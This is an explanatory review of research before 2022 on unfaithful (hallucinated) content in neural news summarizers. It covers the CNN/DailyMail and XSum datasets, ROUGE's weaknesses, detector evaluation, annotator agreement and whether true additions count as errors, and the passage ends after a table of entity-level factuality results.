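# Faithfulness research on neural summarization before 2022, and what still holds for instruction-tuned models

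## What were neural summarizers, and when was a summary unfaithful?

Automatic summarization uses a computer to condense a document into a shorter text that keeps its main content. Neural networks became the dominant method in the second half of the 2010s, and their summaries soon read almost as smoothly as a journalist's. From about 2017, researchers documented that many of these summaries stated things the document did not support, and that the smooth writing concealed these errors. They marked the errors by hand, looked for the causes and built automatic detectors. General language models have since replaced the systems they studied, so the older findings need to be tested again.

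### Copying sentences and writing new ones

An extractive summarizer selects passages, usually whole sentences, from the source document (the text being summarized) and joins them together. Liu and Lapata (2019), in *Text Summarization with Pretrained Encoders*, treat this as a yes-or-no decision about each sentence, and their system scores every sentence and keeps the top three. An abstractive summarizer writes its own sentences and can use words that are not in the document. See, Liu and Manning (2017) explain in *Get To The Point* that copying large chunks of the source guarantees a baseline of grammar and accuracy, but only an abstractive system can paraphrase or generalize. Most earlier research was extractive because abstraction was too hard, and unfaithful summaries became a pressing problem once abstraction began to work.

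The standard abstractive design had two parts. An encoder turned the words of the document into lists of numbers. A decoder then produced the summary one word at a time, assigning a probability to every word in its vocabulary at each step. Researchers trained the system on a single dataset of documents, each paired with a human-written reference summary. Such a model is a fine-tuned summarizer, and its training consisted of making the following quantity small:

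$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(w_t^{*}\mid w_1^{*},\dots,w_{t-1}^{*},D)$$

Here $D$ is the document, $w_t^{*}$ is the $t$-th word of the reference summary, and $T$ is that summary's length. The loss is low when the model gives each reference word a high probability, given the document and the reference words before it.

This formula does not measure whether the document supports the summary. Suppose a reference summary mentions a year that the document never gives. A model that assigns the year a probability of 0.01 incurs a loss of 4.6 on that word, while one that assigns it 0.5 incurs a loss of only 0.7. Training therefore pushes the model toward the year, just as it would toward a word from the document's first line. The document affects the loss only by helping the model predict the reference. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) make the point more cautiously in *On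 Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, writing that this kind of training "does not necessarily reward models for being faithful".

Early neural summaries could be comically wrong. In *Abstractive Text Summarization using Sequence-to-sequence RNNs and Beyond* (2016), Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues gave their headline-writing model a news report about a chemical in broccoli that kills a stomach bacterium. The model wrote "broccoli sprouts contain deadly bacteria". Every content word except "deadly" comes from the report, which does call the cancers the bacterium causes "often fatal". The researchers reported that good outputs were far more common than bad ones.

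See and colleagues tried to reduce such errors with a copy mechanism. At each step their model calculates a number $g$ between 0 and 1, and uses it to mix two sources of words:

$$P(w) = g\,V(w) + (1-g)\,C(w)$$

Here $V(w)$ is the ordinary probability of generating the word $w$ from the vocabulary. $C(w)$ is the probability of copying it, which the model computes by adding up the shares of attention the decoder gives to each occurrence of the word in the document. The model can therefore copy a rare name directly into the summary. On an article about Nigeria's new president, who was confident that he could "thwart criminals", the version with copying kept "thwart", while the version without it substituted a more common verb and wrote that his administration would "destabilize nigeria's economy".

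But copying words did not guarantee a faithful sentence. In the same example, the copying model wrote that the president planned to "fight corruption in the northeast part of nigeria". See and colleagues describe this output as accurate, but in the article the violence is in the northeast, while corruption is a problem across the whole country. The model had joined two true fragments into a claim that is not in the article. It also copied more than its designers wanted. With a further addition to prevent repetition, it reproduced whole article sentences 35% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the human-written references.

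From 2019, the strongest summarizers were pretrained, meaning that the network first learned from a large body of ordinary text. Liu and Lapata used BERT, a language model pretrained on 3.3 billion words, as their encoder and added a decoder with random initial weights. BART pretrained both the encoder and the decoder by training the network to restore corrupted passages. PEGASUS, a model designed for summarization, learned to regenerate whole sentences removed from a document. All three models were then fine-tuned on reference summaries, and this training still did not check whether the source supported the summary. *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency* (Cao, 2021) describes all three models.

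Instruction-tuned models, which spread after 2022, are general language models trained to follow written requests, including requests for summaries, so they don't need a separate model for each dataset. A forerunner dates from 2020, when, as Cao recounts, Stiennon and colleagues showed people pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, trained a second model to predict which one people would prefer, and then trained the summarizer to score well on that prediction. Judges preferred its summaries to the human-written references 61% of the time, against 43% for a model trained only to imitate references. This training rewarded summaries that readers would prefer instead of ones that matched a single reference, so support from the document counted to the extent that readers noticed and valued it.

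### The two news datasets

Most of the research before 2022 used two collections of news articles. The first, CNN/DailyMail, began as a reading test for machines. CNN and the Daily Mail add a few bullet points to their articles, and *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues, 2015) turned these into fill-in-the-blank questions by hiding one name in each bullet. Nallapati and colleagues put the names back and joined the bullets in their original order, which gave each article a reference summary of three or four sentences. The version that See and colleagues used has 287,226 training pairs and 11,490 test pairs.

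Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, built the second dataset, XSum, because they found that existing datasets favored extractive methods. They collected 226,711 BBC articles from 2010 to 2017. Each opens with a professionally written introductory sentence, which the BBC's web pages label separately. They used that sentence as the reference summary and the rest of the article as the source document.

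To compare abstractiveness, meaning how far a summary's wording departs from its document, Narayan and colleagues counted the words and word sequences in each reference summary that never occur in the article:

| | CNN | Daily Mail | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average document length (words) | 761 | 653 | 431 |
| Average reference summary length (words) | 46 | 55 | 23 |
| New single words | 17% | 17% | 36% |
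| New two-word sequences | 54% | 54% | 83% |
| New four-word sequences | 80% | 80% | 98% |

CNN/DailyMail's summaries reword their articles less than XSum's do, in line with the dataset's reputation. Its editors did reword a good deal, as shown by the two-word sequences that appear in the summaries but not in the articles. Models trained on the dataset could still do well by copying, partly because news articles put their main points first.

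XSum uses each news article's opening sentence as the reference summary and removes it from the text to be summarized. Journalists expect readers to see that sentence together with the article, so they may state a fact there and nowhere else. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, found that the sentence often contained details, such as first names, that the remaining text lacked. They therefore put it back before asking annotators to judge machine summaries. Training on such references is one suspected cause of invented details.

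### Faithful and factual

A summary is faithful if the source document states or implies everything in it, and factual if everything in it is true. As Cao points out, a faithful summary of an inaccurate article will repeat its mistakes. A summary that adds correct background from elsewhere is factual but unfaithful. Papers often blur the distinction by using "factual consistency", or just "factuality", to mean agreement with the document.

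Unsupported content, which most papers call hallucination, is anything in a summary that the document neither states nor implies. Maynez and colleagues divide it into intrinsic errors, which misuse material from the document, and extrinsic errors, which add material absent from it. Their main example is an XSum article about Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative MP who had just won his party's primary for the London mayoral election. The article names Labour's Sadiq Khan as his likely main rival and Boris Johnson as the current mayor.

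One model's summary opened with "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". This is an intrinsic error because Khan, London and the office of mayor all appear in the article, but nothing in it indicates that Khan had held the office. Another model called the candidate "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith". "Nigel" is an extrinsic error because the name appears nowhere in the article. UKIP, a rival party, does appear, in a remark about voters whom Goldsmith hoped to win over. A third summary placed the election in "2016". The year is also extrinsic because it is not in the article, but it is correct, and the BBC's own opening sentence included it.

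A true addition does not make the whole summary factual. The summary with the correct year also called the candidate "Zac Goldwin", a name no Conservative member of parliament had, so Maynez and colleagues counted it as neither faithful nor factual. They were willing to accept unsupported content if it was true, but not all researchers agreed.

Researchers did not all define intrinsic and extrinsic errors the same way. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization*, call an error intrinsic if the document contradicts it, and extrinsic if the document neither supports nor contradicts it. This definition changes how some errors are classified. A fourth summary called Goldsmith a "former London mayoral candidate". Maynez and colleagues class this as intrinsic because it recombines terms from the article. Under the later definition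 it would be extrinsic, because the article does not establish whether he had stood before. "Nigel" could change from extrinsic to intrinsic, because the article calls the man Zac. Counts of the two types from different studies are comparable only if the studies used the same definitions.

### Why word overlap missed these errors

The standard score for summaries in this period was ROUGE, which measures how many words or word sequences a summary shares with the reference summary. For sequences of length $n$, recall $R$ is the share of the reference's sequences that also appear in the summary, and precision $P$ is the share of the summary's sequences that appear in the reference. Researchers usually report the two combined:

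$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

ROUGE-1 counts matching single words, and ROUGE-2 counts matching pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the weakness with two sentences, "I am writing my paper in Vancouver" and the same sentence with "not" after "am". The "not" reverses the meaning but lowers the ROUGE scores very little. With the first sentence as the reference, all seven of its words appear in the second, which has eight, so recall is 1, precision is 7/8 and ROUGE-1 is 0.93. ROUGE-L is also 0.93, and ROUGE-2, which the extra word affects most, is 0.77.

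A good summary can score much lower. For an article on people-smuggling whose reference read "cnn investigation uncovers the business inside a human smuggling ring", See and colleagues propose "smugglers profit from desperate migrants" as a valid alternative, but it scores zero because it shares no word with the reference. The Goldsmith summaries show that both problems also occur outside constructed examples. The summary saying that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had been elected mayor had a ROUGE-1 score of 45.7 out of 100, while the best system that Maynez and colleagues tested averaged 38.4 across 500 articles.

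ROUGE also never looks at the source document. If the reference itself contains unsupported content, a summary gains points by repeating it.

### How researchers judged a detector

Many of the proposed replacements drew on entailment, also called natural language inference (NLI). The task is to decide whether one text, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. For example, "I am writing my paper in Vancouver" implies "I am writing a paper", contradicts "I am not writing a paper", and leaves open whether the paper is any good. If the document is the premise and the summary is the hypothesis, the summary is faithful when the document implies it. If the document contradicts the summary or leaves it open, something in the summary lacks support.

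Researchers tested such scores by comparing them with human judgments of the same summaries. They often used correlation, which is 1 if the score and the judgments rise together perfectly and 0 if they show no such relation. Pearson correlation measures how closely the two follow a straight line, and Spearman correlation measures how similarly they rank the summaries. Wang and colleagues had three annotators judge each sentence of a summary, took the majority verdict for each sentence and averaged these verdicts over the summary. The Pearson correlation between ROUGE-2 and these averages was 0.18 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.09 on XSum. Squaring 0.18 shows that ROUGE-2 accounted for about 3% of the variation in the human scores on CNN/DailyMail.

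The other common measure treats the score as a detector that must call each summary faithful or unfaithful. Plain accuracy misleads here, because the mix of summaries varies so much. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, brought together six annotated datasets in which the share of faithful summaries ran from 6.6% to 90.6%. They chose balanced accuracy as their main measure:

$$\text{BAcc} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN}+\frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

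$TP$ is the number of faithful summaries that the detector labels faithful, and $FN$ is the number that it labels unfaithful. $TN$ is the number of unfaithful summaries that it labels unfaithful, and $FP$ is the number that it labels faithful. The formula averages the detector's accuracy on faithful and unfaithful summaries, with equal weight for each group whatever its size. Most metrics produce a graded score, so they also need a cut-off. Laban and colleagues chose one for each dataset using a separate validation set.

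Suppose that 90 of 100 summaries are faithful. A detector that labels every summary faithful has an accuracy of 90%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of 100% on the faithful summaries and 0% on the unfaithful ones, is 50%, the same as guessing. A second detector correctly labels 72 of the 90 faithful summaries and 6 of the 10 unfaithful ones. Its accuracy is lower, at 78%, but its balanced accuracy is 70%. It flags 24 summaries as unfaithful, and 18 of those flags, or three in four, are wrong. That share grows as unfaithful summaries become rarer, even if the detector's balanced accuracy stays the same.

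## How often did annotators find unsupported content, and how far did they agree?

A detector's balanced accuracy is measured against human labels, so it is only as reliable as those labels. In the several sets of labels that researchers produced between 2017 and 2021, the share of summaries counted as unfaithful ranges from under 10% to over 90%. Some of that spread comes from differences in the summarizers and datasets. Much of the rest comes from what researchers asked annotators to mark and how they combined the answers. Annotators also disagreed a good deal when they followed the same instructions.

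### The first counts

The earliest count comes from Cao, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Faithful to the Original*. They studied headline writing, in which a model condenses the first sentence of a newswire article from about 30 words to about eight. Of the headlines that a standard encoder-decoder model generated for 100 randomly chosen test sentences, they labelled 68 faithful, 27 fake and 5 too incomplete to judge. In one fake's source sentence, officials had postponed the repatriation of Bosnian Muslims after the UN refugee agency left a joint scheme for returning refugees. In the model's headline, the Muslims themselves were postponed and the agency was pulling out of Bosnia.

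The often-repeated figure of "nearly 30%" comes from the 27 fakes. The sample is small, with a 95% margin of sampling error of about 9 points either way, and Cao and colleagues do not report how many people judged the headlines or how well they agreed. The figure also describes only one model, which condensed single sentences. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) nevertheless cites it as the error rate of neural abstractive summarization in general.

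In 2019 Falke and colleagues collected judgments on summaries from three systems trained on CNN/DailyMail. According to Laban and colleagues, the aim was to test whether a detector would rank a correct summary above an incorrect one for the same document. SummaC includes 1,681 summaries from this collection, and about half are faithful. Because the summaries were gathered for a ranking test, that share is a poor guide to how often the systems erred.

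Kryściński and colleagues published a critical evaluation of summarization research in the same year, which Pagnoni and colleagues cite as further evidence that word overlap is a poor guide to factuality. Kryściński's group then built a detector called FactCC and needed labeled summaries to test it. They tried crowd workers first, but the workers agreed so little that the researchers did the labeling themselves. They labeled 85% of the items as faithful.

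That result looks far better than the other early ones, partly because each item was a single sentence. A CNN/DailyMail summary has about three sentences, and one unfaithful sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. If 85% of sentences were faithful and errors were independent, only 61% of three-sentence summaries would be faithful.

### Three trained annotators on XSum

The study by Maynez and colleagues was larger and more careful. They sampled 500 articles at random from the XSum test set and, for each one, collected summaries from four neural systems plus the BBC's own opening sentence. Three annotators, all fluent in English and trained in two pilot rounds, read all 2,500 article-summary pairs. They ignored the quality of the writing and highlighted any part of a summary that the article did not support, labeling it intrinsic or extrinsic. A summary counted as unfaithful if all three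 annotators had marked at least one word in common.

| Writer of the summary | With an intrinsic error | With an extrinsic error | With either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator (the copying model of See and colleagues) | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% |
| Convolutional network | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% |
| Transformer without pretraining | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% |
| Transformer started from BERT | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% |
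| BBC journalists (reference summary) | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% |

The Transformer is the network design that BERT and BART also use. The version that started from BERT had the lowest overall rate of unsupported content, but only by two points over the pointer-generator.

Surprisingly, the bottom row shows that by this count professional journalists were as unfaithful as the systems, because their opening sentences add details that are not in the rest of the article. The journalists made intrinsic errors, which misstate what the article does contain, at less than half the rate of any system. Extrinsic content was common in both the journalists' and the systems' summaries, and the table does not separate true additions from false ones.

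A rate per summary also doesn't measure how much of each summary is unsupported. The pointer-generator and the BERT-based model had nearly the same share of summaries with extrinsic errors, but annotators highlighted 12,075 words as extrinsic in the pointer-generator's output and 9,302 in the BERT-based model's. The highlighted stretches averaged 8.5 and 6.1 words respectively, in summaries about one sentence long.

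### What kinds of errors there were

Pagnoni and colleagues thought a verdict of faithful or unfaithful gave developers too little information, so they divided errors into seven types at three levels: errors within a single statement, errors in how statements connect, and statements that a reader cannot check against the article.

Their examples all summarize the same short passage. In it, the FDA, the US drug regulator, approves the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after the 2014 outbreak. Scientists first had to sequence the virus's DNA, then identify possible vaccines and run successful trials. Scientists think a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely to be ready by the end of the year, although trials have started.

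| Level | Error type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | Predicate | The action or relation | The FDA rejected the Ebola vaccine |
| Statement | Entity | Who or what takes part, or their attributes | The FDA approved the COVID-19 vaccine |
| Statement | Circumstance | Time, place, manner or degree of certainty | The approval came in 2014 |
| Connection | Coreference | A pronoun or other reference with a wrong or missing antecedent | "They say...", when nobody has been mentioned |
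| Connection | Discourse link | The order or causal link between statements | Scientists run trials first, then sequence the DNA |
| Checkability | Out of article | Information absent from the article | China has started trials |
| Checkability | Grammar | Wording too broken to have a clear meaning | "The Ebola vaccine accepted have already started" |

The out-of-article type roughly corresponds to extrinsic errors. An invented name such as "Nigel Goldsmith" is extrinsic under Maynez and colleagues' scheme, but an annotator using the seven types could reasonably call it an entity error.

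Pagnoni and colleagues built their dataset, FRANK, from 250 CNN/DailyMail articles with summaries by five systems and 250 XSum articles with summaries by four. The resulting 2,250 summaries contained 4,942 sentences. Three crowd workers judged whether each sentence was faithful and, if not, chose the type or types of error. The researchers admitted only workers who scored at least 85% on a qualification test, and blocked those who missed too many deliberately corrupted sentences planted in the task. A summary counted as incorrect if a majority of the workers found an error in at least one of its sentences.

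The first column of figures below shows the share of each system's summaries that were incorrect. The other columns break those incorrect summaries down by the four most informative types of error. A summary can contain more than one type.

| System | Incorrect | Entity | Coreference | Out of article | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CNN/DailyMail** | | | | | |
| Basic encoder-decoder | 74.8% | 46% | 15% | 14% | 24% |
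| Pointer-generator | 26.5% | 46% | 39% | 4% | 21% |
| Bottom-Up | 62.6% | 56% | 17% | 6% | 21% |
| BertSum | 27.2% | 37% | 23% | 13% | 10% |
| BART | 23.8% | 25% | 33% | 17% | 17% |
| **XSum** | | | | | |
| Pointer-generator | 96.9% | 28% | 1% | 34% | 13% |
| Convolutional network | 89.8% | 24% | 1% | 45% | 1% |
| Transformer without pretraining | 96.9% | 32% | 0% | 44% | 1% |
| Transformer started from BERT | 83.7% | 25% | 0% | 38% | 3% |

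Bottom-Up is a pointer-generator that first selects which phrases of the article it may copy, and BertSum is Liu and Lapata's BERT-based abstractive system.

On average, 43% of summaries had errors on CNN/DailyMail and 92% on XSum. The pointer-generator was tested on both datasets, so it shows the dataset's effect most clearly. It copied long passages on CNN/DailyMail, and about a quarter of its summaries had errors, compared with almost all of them on XSum, where training on the reference summaries rewards rewording and outside detail.

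The kinds of error also varied by dataset and model. XSum's single-sentence summaries leave almost no room for coreference errors, and content from outside the article was the most common error there. On CNN/DailyMail, coreference errors appeared in 15% of the basic model's incorrect summaries and 33% of BART's. Multiplying these shares by each model's overall error rate gives about 11% of all the basic model's summaries and 8% of BART's. BART's share was higher because pretraining had reduced other errors more.

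### How the labeling rules moved the rate

Pagnoni and colleagues took FRANK's XSum summaries directly from Maynez and colleagues' study of four systems, but reported higher rates of faulty summaries for every system. The gap is 11 points for the BERT-based model (83.7% against 73.1%) and nearly 22 for the pointer-generator (96.9% against 75.3%). Two differences in the rules tend to raise FRANK's rates. FRANK required only a majority of annotators to agree, which is easier to reach than the unanimity on a particular word that Maynez and colleagues required. FRANK's annotators could also fail a sentence for bad grammar, which affected 13% of the pointer-generator's incorrect summaries.

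The same annotations can produce different estimates of how many summaries are faithful. In the study by Maynez and colleagues, 23% of summaries were faithful, averaged over the five sources of summaries. When Laban and colleagues converted the same 2,500 summaries for SummaC, the share was only 10.2%. Both figures treat intrinsic and extrinsic errors alike, so that does not explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that Laban and colleagues accepted marks from fewer than three annotators, though they do not state a threshold.

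FRANK's share of faithful summaries also fell, from 40% to 33%, when Laban and colleagues converted its annotations. In the original count, a summary failed only if two workers objected to the same sentence. Laban and colleagues required a majority of workers to find the entire summary error-free, so two objections to different sentences were enough to fail it.

PolyTope has the lowest share of faithful summaries in SummaC, at 6.6%, and SummEval has the highest, at 90.6%, though both cover CNN/DailyMail articles. They also have fairly similar mixes of extractive and abstractive summarizers, with four extractive systems out of ten in PolyTope and seven out of 23 in SummEval.

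PolyTope comes from Huang, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *What Have We Achieved on Text Summarization?*, who wanted to measure the quality of summaries as a whole. They hired three annotators with a background in linguistics through a language-services company. Each one marked the errors in ten systems' summaries of 50 articles, for a total of 1,500 summaries. The annotators chose among eight kinds of error, three of them matters of fluency. The other five came under the heading of accuracy:

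- Addition: irrelevant material from the article.
- Omission: a missing key point.
- Intrinsic inaccuracy: a misrepresentation of something in the article.
- Extrinsic inaccuracy: content that is absent from the article and also false.
- Positive-negative aspect: a reversal such as "push" for "don't push".

Addition and omission are errors in the choice of content, so a summary can have both even when the article supports every word of it. When Laban and colleagues reduced PolyTope to two labels, they counted a summary as inconsistent if it had any of the five accuracy errors, which include addition and omission.

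Under this rule, the simplest system tested, which copies an article's first three sentences, had no inaccuracies of any kind in its 150 summaries, but it had 329 additions and 196 omissions. Another extractive system, SummaRuNNer, also had no inaccuracies, but only 10 of its 150 summaries were free of marked errors.

In SummEval, annotators rated each summary from 1 to 5 on four separate qualities, including relevance and consistency with the article. The consistency question was therefore narrower, since a poor choice of content could lower the relevance score without lowering the consistency score. Laban and colleagues labeled a summary consistent only if every annotator gave it a 5 for consistency, and nine in ten summaries still passed.

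In *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022) later relabeled PolyTope so that additions, omissions and repetition no longer made a summary inconsistent. Under this rule, the error counts published by Huang and colleagues imply that all 600 summaries by the four extractive systems are faithful. BART had two inaccuracies, so at most two of its 150 summaries are unfaithful. Counting the other systems the same way gives at least 1,236 faithful summaries out of 1,500 overall, or 82%. So most of the gap with SummEval comes from counting choosing the wrong content as inconsistency.

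Removing those categories does not bring PolyTope into line with FRANK, though. Five of its abstractive systems also appear in FRANK's CNN/DailyMail half:

| System | PolyTope: inaccuracies and reversals in 150 summaries | FRANK: share of summaries with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Basic encoder-decoder | 349 | 74.8% |
| Bottom-Up | 75 | 62.6% |
| Pointer-generator | 14 to 16, depending on the version | 26.5% |
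| BertSum | 7 | 27.2% |
| BART | 2 | 23.8% |

The two studies rank the systems in nearly the same order but report very different error rates. PolyTope found at most 1.3% of BART's summaries unfaithful, compared with almost 24% in FRANK. Part of the gap comes from coreference and grammar errors, which PolyTope's annotators would not have marked as inaccuracies. But at least half of BART's incorrect summaries in FRANK, or about 12% of all its summaries there, had neither kind of error. The rest of the gap could come from the different articles, from PolyTope's linguists overlooking errors, or from FRANK's crowd workers marking errors that were not there. It is not possible to tell which from the published figures. Comparisons between systems within one study are therefore more reliable than any single study's error rate.

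### How far annotators agreed

Raw agreement misleads for the same reason as plain accuracy: two people who label almost everything faithful will mostly agree. Researchers therefore usually report kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected if annotators assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which Wang and colleagues used, also corrects for chance agreement.

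Tang and colleagues describe two further datasets that are useful for comparison. In CLIFF, published by Shuyang Cao and Lu Wang in 2021, two experts classified individual words in the output of recent fine-tuned summarizers. In a 2022 dataset by Meng Cao, Dong and Cheung, annotators judged one named entity at a time.

| Annotations | Annotators | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues, XSum | 3 trained annotators | Each word: faithful, intrinsic or extrinsic | 0.67 to 0.73 |
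| Wang and colleagues, CNN/DailyMail | 3 crowd workers | Each sentence: consistent or not | 0.51 |
| Wang and colleagues, XSum | 3 crowd workers | Each sentence: consistent or not | 0.34 |
| FRANK, both datasets | 3 screened crowd workers | Each sentence: faithful or not | 0.58 |
| FRANK, both datasets | 3 screened crowd workers | The type of error, once all three saw one | 0.39 |
| CLIFF, CNN/DailyMail | 2 experts | Each word: four categories | 0.45 |
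| CLIFF, XSum | 2 experts | Each word: four categories | 0.35 |
| Meng Cao and colleagues, XSum | 2 authors, 3 graduate students | Each entity: four categories | 0.81 |

Other papers often quote agreement of 0.80 for the annotations by Maynez and colleagues and 0.53 for FRANK. Those figures come from Laban and colleagues, who recalculated agreement for their own collection, where each summary has a single label. Agreement, like the error rates, depends on the unit used to calculate it.

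The studies used different units and categories, so the table is not a ranking of the annotator teams. CLIFF's two experts agreed about as poorly as Wang and colleagues' crowd workers, so expertise alone did not produce agreement. Both studies found less agreement on XSum than on CNN/DailyMail, even though Wang and colleagues had restored the missing opening sentence to the XSum articles. Heavy rewording leaves more room for dispute over what an article implies. Agreement was highest on the narrowest question, whether a particular name or number was right.

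PolyTope has no comparable figure. Huang and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 0.86 between annotators on 20 documents, but each summary in the main study had only one annotator.

Most datasets had three annotators per summary, and adding more improved agreement up to a point. Falke and colleagues compared crowd workers' verdicts with those of experts. Pagnoni and colleagues report that this study found a kappa of 0.65 with three workers and at most 0.74 even with more than nine. Laban and colleagues cite the same study as finding that good agreement can take as many as eight annotators per summary.

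Pagnoni and colleagues did better with three workers per sentence. On 201 sentences, the workers' majority verdict agreed with one expert's at a kappa of 0.86. They credit the screening of workers and the typology of errors, which gave workers definite things to look for. The workers agreed much less with each other, at a kappa of 0.58, but voting cancels out independent mistakes. If three people are each right 90% of the time and err independently, their majority will be right 97% of the time.

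When two FRANK workers marked a coreference error and the third disagreed, the third saw no error at all in about 70% of cases. Pagnoni and colleagues had noticed the same thing in training. After reading the article, people know who "they" refers to and do not notice that the summary lacks this information. Two of the three workers must have missed some of these errors, so majority voting left them out of the count.

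The most direct evidence of unreliable labels comes from summaries that two teams judged independently. While merging nine datasets and removing duplicates, Tang and colleagues found 100 summaries labeled consistent in one dataset and inconsistent in another. They settled these conflicts by their own judgment. Ninety-eight of the summaries were in both FRANK and the collection by Maynez and colleagues, and two were in both FRANK and SummEval. FRANK has only 1,000 XSum summaries, so its labels conflicted with those of Maynez and colleagues on at least about one in ten of the summaries they shared.

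Error types were even less consistent. Tang and colleagues mapped four datasets onto a common set of categories and found that BART's XSum summaries had mostly intrinsic errors in one dataset and more extrinsic errors in another. They also found that some of the original labels had the two types swapped. A detector may therefore seem weak on intrinsic errors only because the annotators distinguished the two types differently.

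### Agreement on newer summarizers

Tang and colleagues merged nine datasets, all of which cover fine-tuned or older systems, and urged researchers to annotate summaries by large language models next. Within their collection, annotators did not agree more when the summarizers were better. CLIFF and the dataset by Meng Cao and colleagues both use the strongest fine-tuned models of their time, but agreement is near the bottom of the range for CLIFF and near the top for the other. How the researchers posed the question seems to have mattered more than how good the summaries were.

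One reason to expect lower kappas for instruction-tuned models, even from equally careful annotators, is that the same raw agreement gives a lower kappa when errors are rare. Suppose two annotators agree on 90% of summaries. If each labels half of them unfaithful, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.80. If each labels only a tenth unfaithful, chance agreement is 82% and kappa drops to 0.44. Any study of summarizers that rarely err will face this problem, so it should report raw agreement and the error rate along with kappa.

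Longer sources make annotation harder, because an annotator has to search the whole text to confirm that a claim has no support. An annotator can reread a short XSum article for every doubtful phrase, but not a novel or the transcript of a long meeting. In dialogue, annotators must also work out who "I" and "you" are, and Tang and colleagues mention wrong references as a typical error in dialogue summaries. FRANK's workers overlooked reference errors even in short news summaries.

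As with automatic detectors, false alarms make up a larger share of what annotators flag when errors are rare. If 5 of 100 summaries are unfaithful, an annotator who judges any summary correctly 95% of the time will on average flag almost five unfaithful summaries and almost five faithful ones, and so report nearly twice the true error rate. A majority vote of three such annotators, if their mistakes are independent, would on average flag between five and six summaries, fewer than one of them wrongly. When only one annotator judges each summary, as in PolyTope, a reported error rate of a few percent could be mostly false alarms.

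## Is a true statement that the document does not contain an error?

One model's summary of an article about Zac Goldsmith dated London's mayoral election to 2016, which was correct but not stated in the article. Two annotators can agree on both facts and still disagree about whether to mark an error, because they have different ideas of what a summary is for. Most of the unsupported content on XSum was extrinsic, meaning it added information not found in the article, so the decision to count true additions as errors could change the error rates a great deal.

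### A strict and a tolerant standard

Under a strict standard, anything that the document neither states nor implies is an error, even if it is true. People read a summary to learn what the article says, and they normally assume that every sentence comes from it. If a summarizer adds a fact from elsewhere, a reader may cite the article for something it doesn't contain. The strict standard also takes less work to apply, since an annotator needs to check the summary only against the document. Laban and colleagues adopt it in SummaC, where they call a summary with correct outside background accurate but inconsistent. *HALoGEN* (2025), a benchmark for hallucination in large language models, still applies this standard, counting unsupported statements in summaries as hallucinated "even if factually correct".

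Maynez and colleagues accept material from outside the document if it improves the summary and the result is true to both the document and the relevant background knowledge. A true addition that does not improve the summary would therefore fail their standard. They argue that people who summarize in their own words naturally draw on what they already know. A good sports report, for example, reflects an understanding of the game. They also acknowledge that researchers had reached no consensus.

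One of their examples shows that the boundary is blurred. An article might mention Barack Obama and the office of the president without saying that Obama holds it. By their definitions, a journalist who then writes "President Obama" has committed an intrinsic error, though few readers would object. Deciding what a document implies always takes some background knowledge, so the disagreement between the two sides is partly about how much of it an annotator may use.

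### Why the choice made little difference in 2020

Maynez and colleagues tested how often unsupported content was true. They took 1,869 machine summaries in which annotators had marked something unsupported, and asked three annotators to check, using the article, Wikipedia and Google, whether each was true. A summary counted as true only if all three said so. The annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88 to 0.91.

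| System | Summaries with extrinsic content | Of all summaries: extrinsic content, but true | True share of those with extrinsic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 63.3% | 2.2% | 3.5% |
| Convolutional network | 71.5% | 5.0% | 7.0% |
| Transformer without pretraining | 68.1% | 3.4% | 5.0% |
| Transformer started from BERT | 64.1% | 6.6% | 10.3% |

The paper is often cited as finding that over 90% of the best system's unsupported content was false, but by its own counts the figure is just under 90%. The higher figure seems to come from treating 6.6% of all summaries as 6.6% of those with extrinsic content. The test also understates how many individual additions were true, because a summary failed if it contained even one false detail.

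Even so, the choice of standard hardly changed how the systems compared. Under the strict standard, error rates run from 73.1% for the BERT-based model to 79.3% for the Transformer without pretraining. Accepting true additions lowers the range to 65.3–74.7%, and the four systems stay in the same order. In SummaC, Laban and colleagues labeled both intrinsic and extrinsic errors "inconsistent" because Maynez and colleagues had found that the systems' extrinsic content was mostly false.

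The choice of standard mattered much more for the reference summaries written by journalists. Maynez and colleagues assumed, without checking, that the extrinsic content in these references was true. The references score level with the systems under the strict standard but would score far better under the tolerant one.

### "Hallucinated but Factual!"

In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) checked additions one at a time to see how many were true, which checking whole summaries could not show. They had BART summarize 800 randomly chosen XSum articles and extracted 2,838 entities from the summaries, such as names, places, dates and numbers. Annotators decided whether the article supported each entity and, if it did not, searched online to see whether it was true. They labeled an entity false if they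 could neither confirm nor refute it.

| Label | Entities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 1,921 | 67.7% |
| True addition | 441 | 15.5% |
| False addition | 421 | 14.8% |
| Intrinsic error | 55 | 1.9% |

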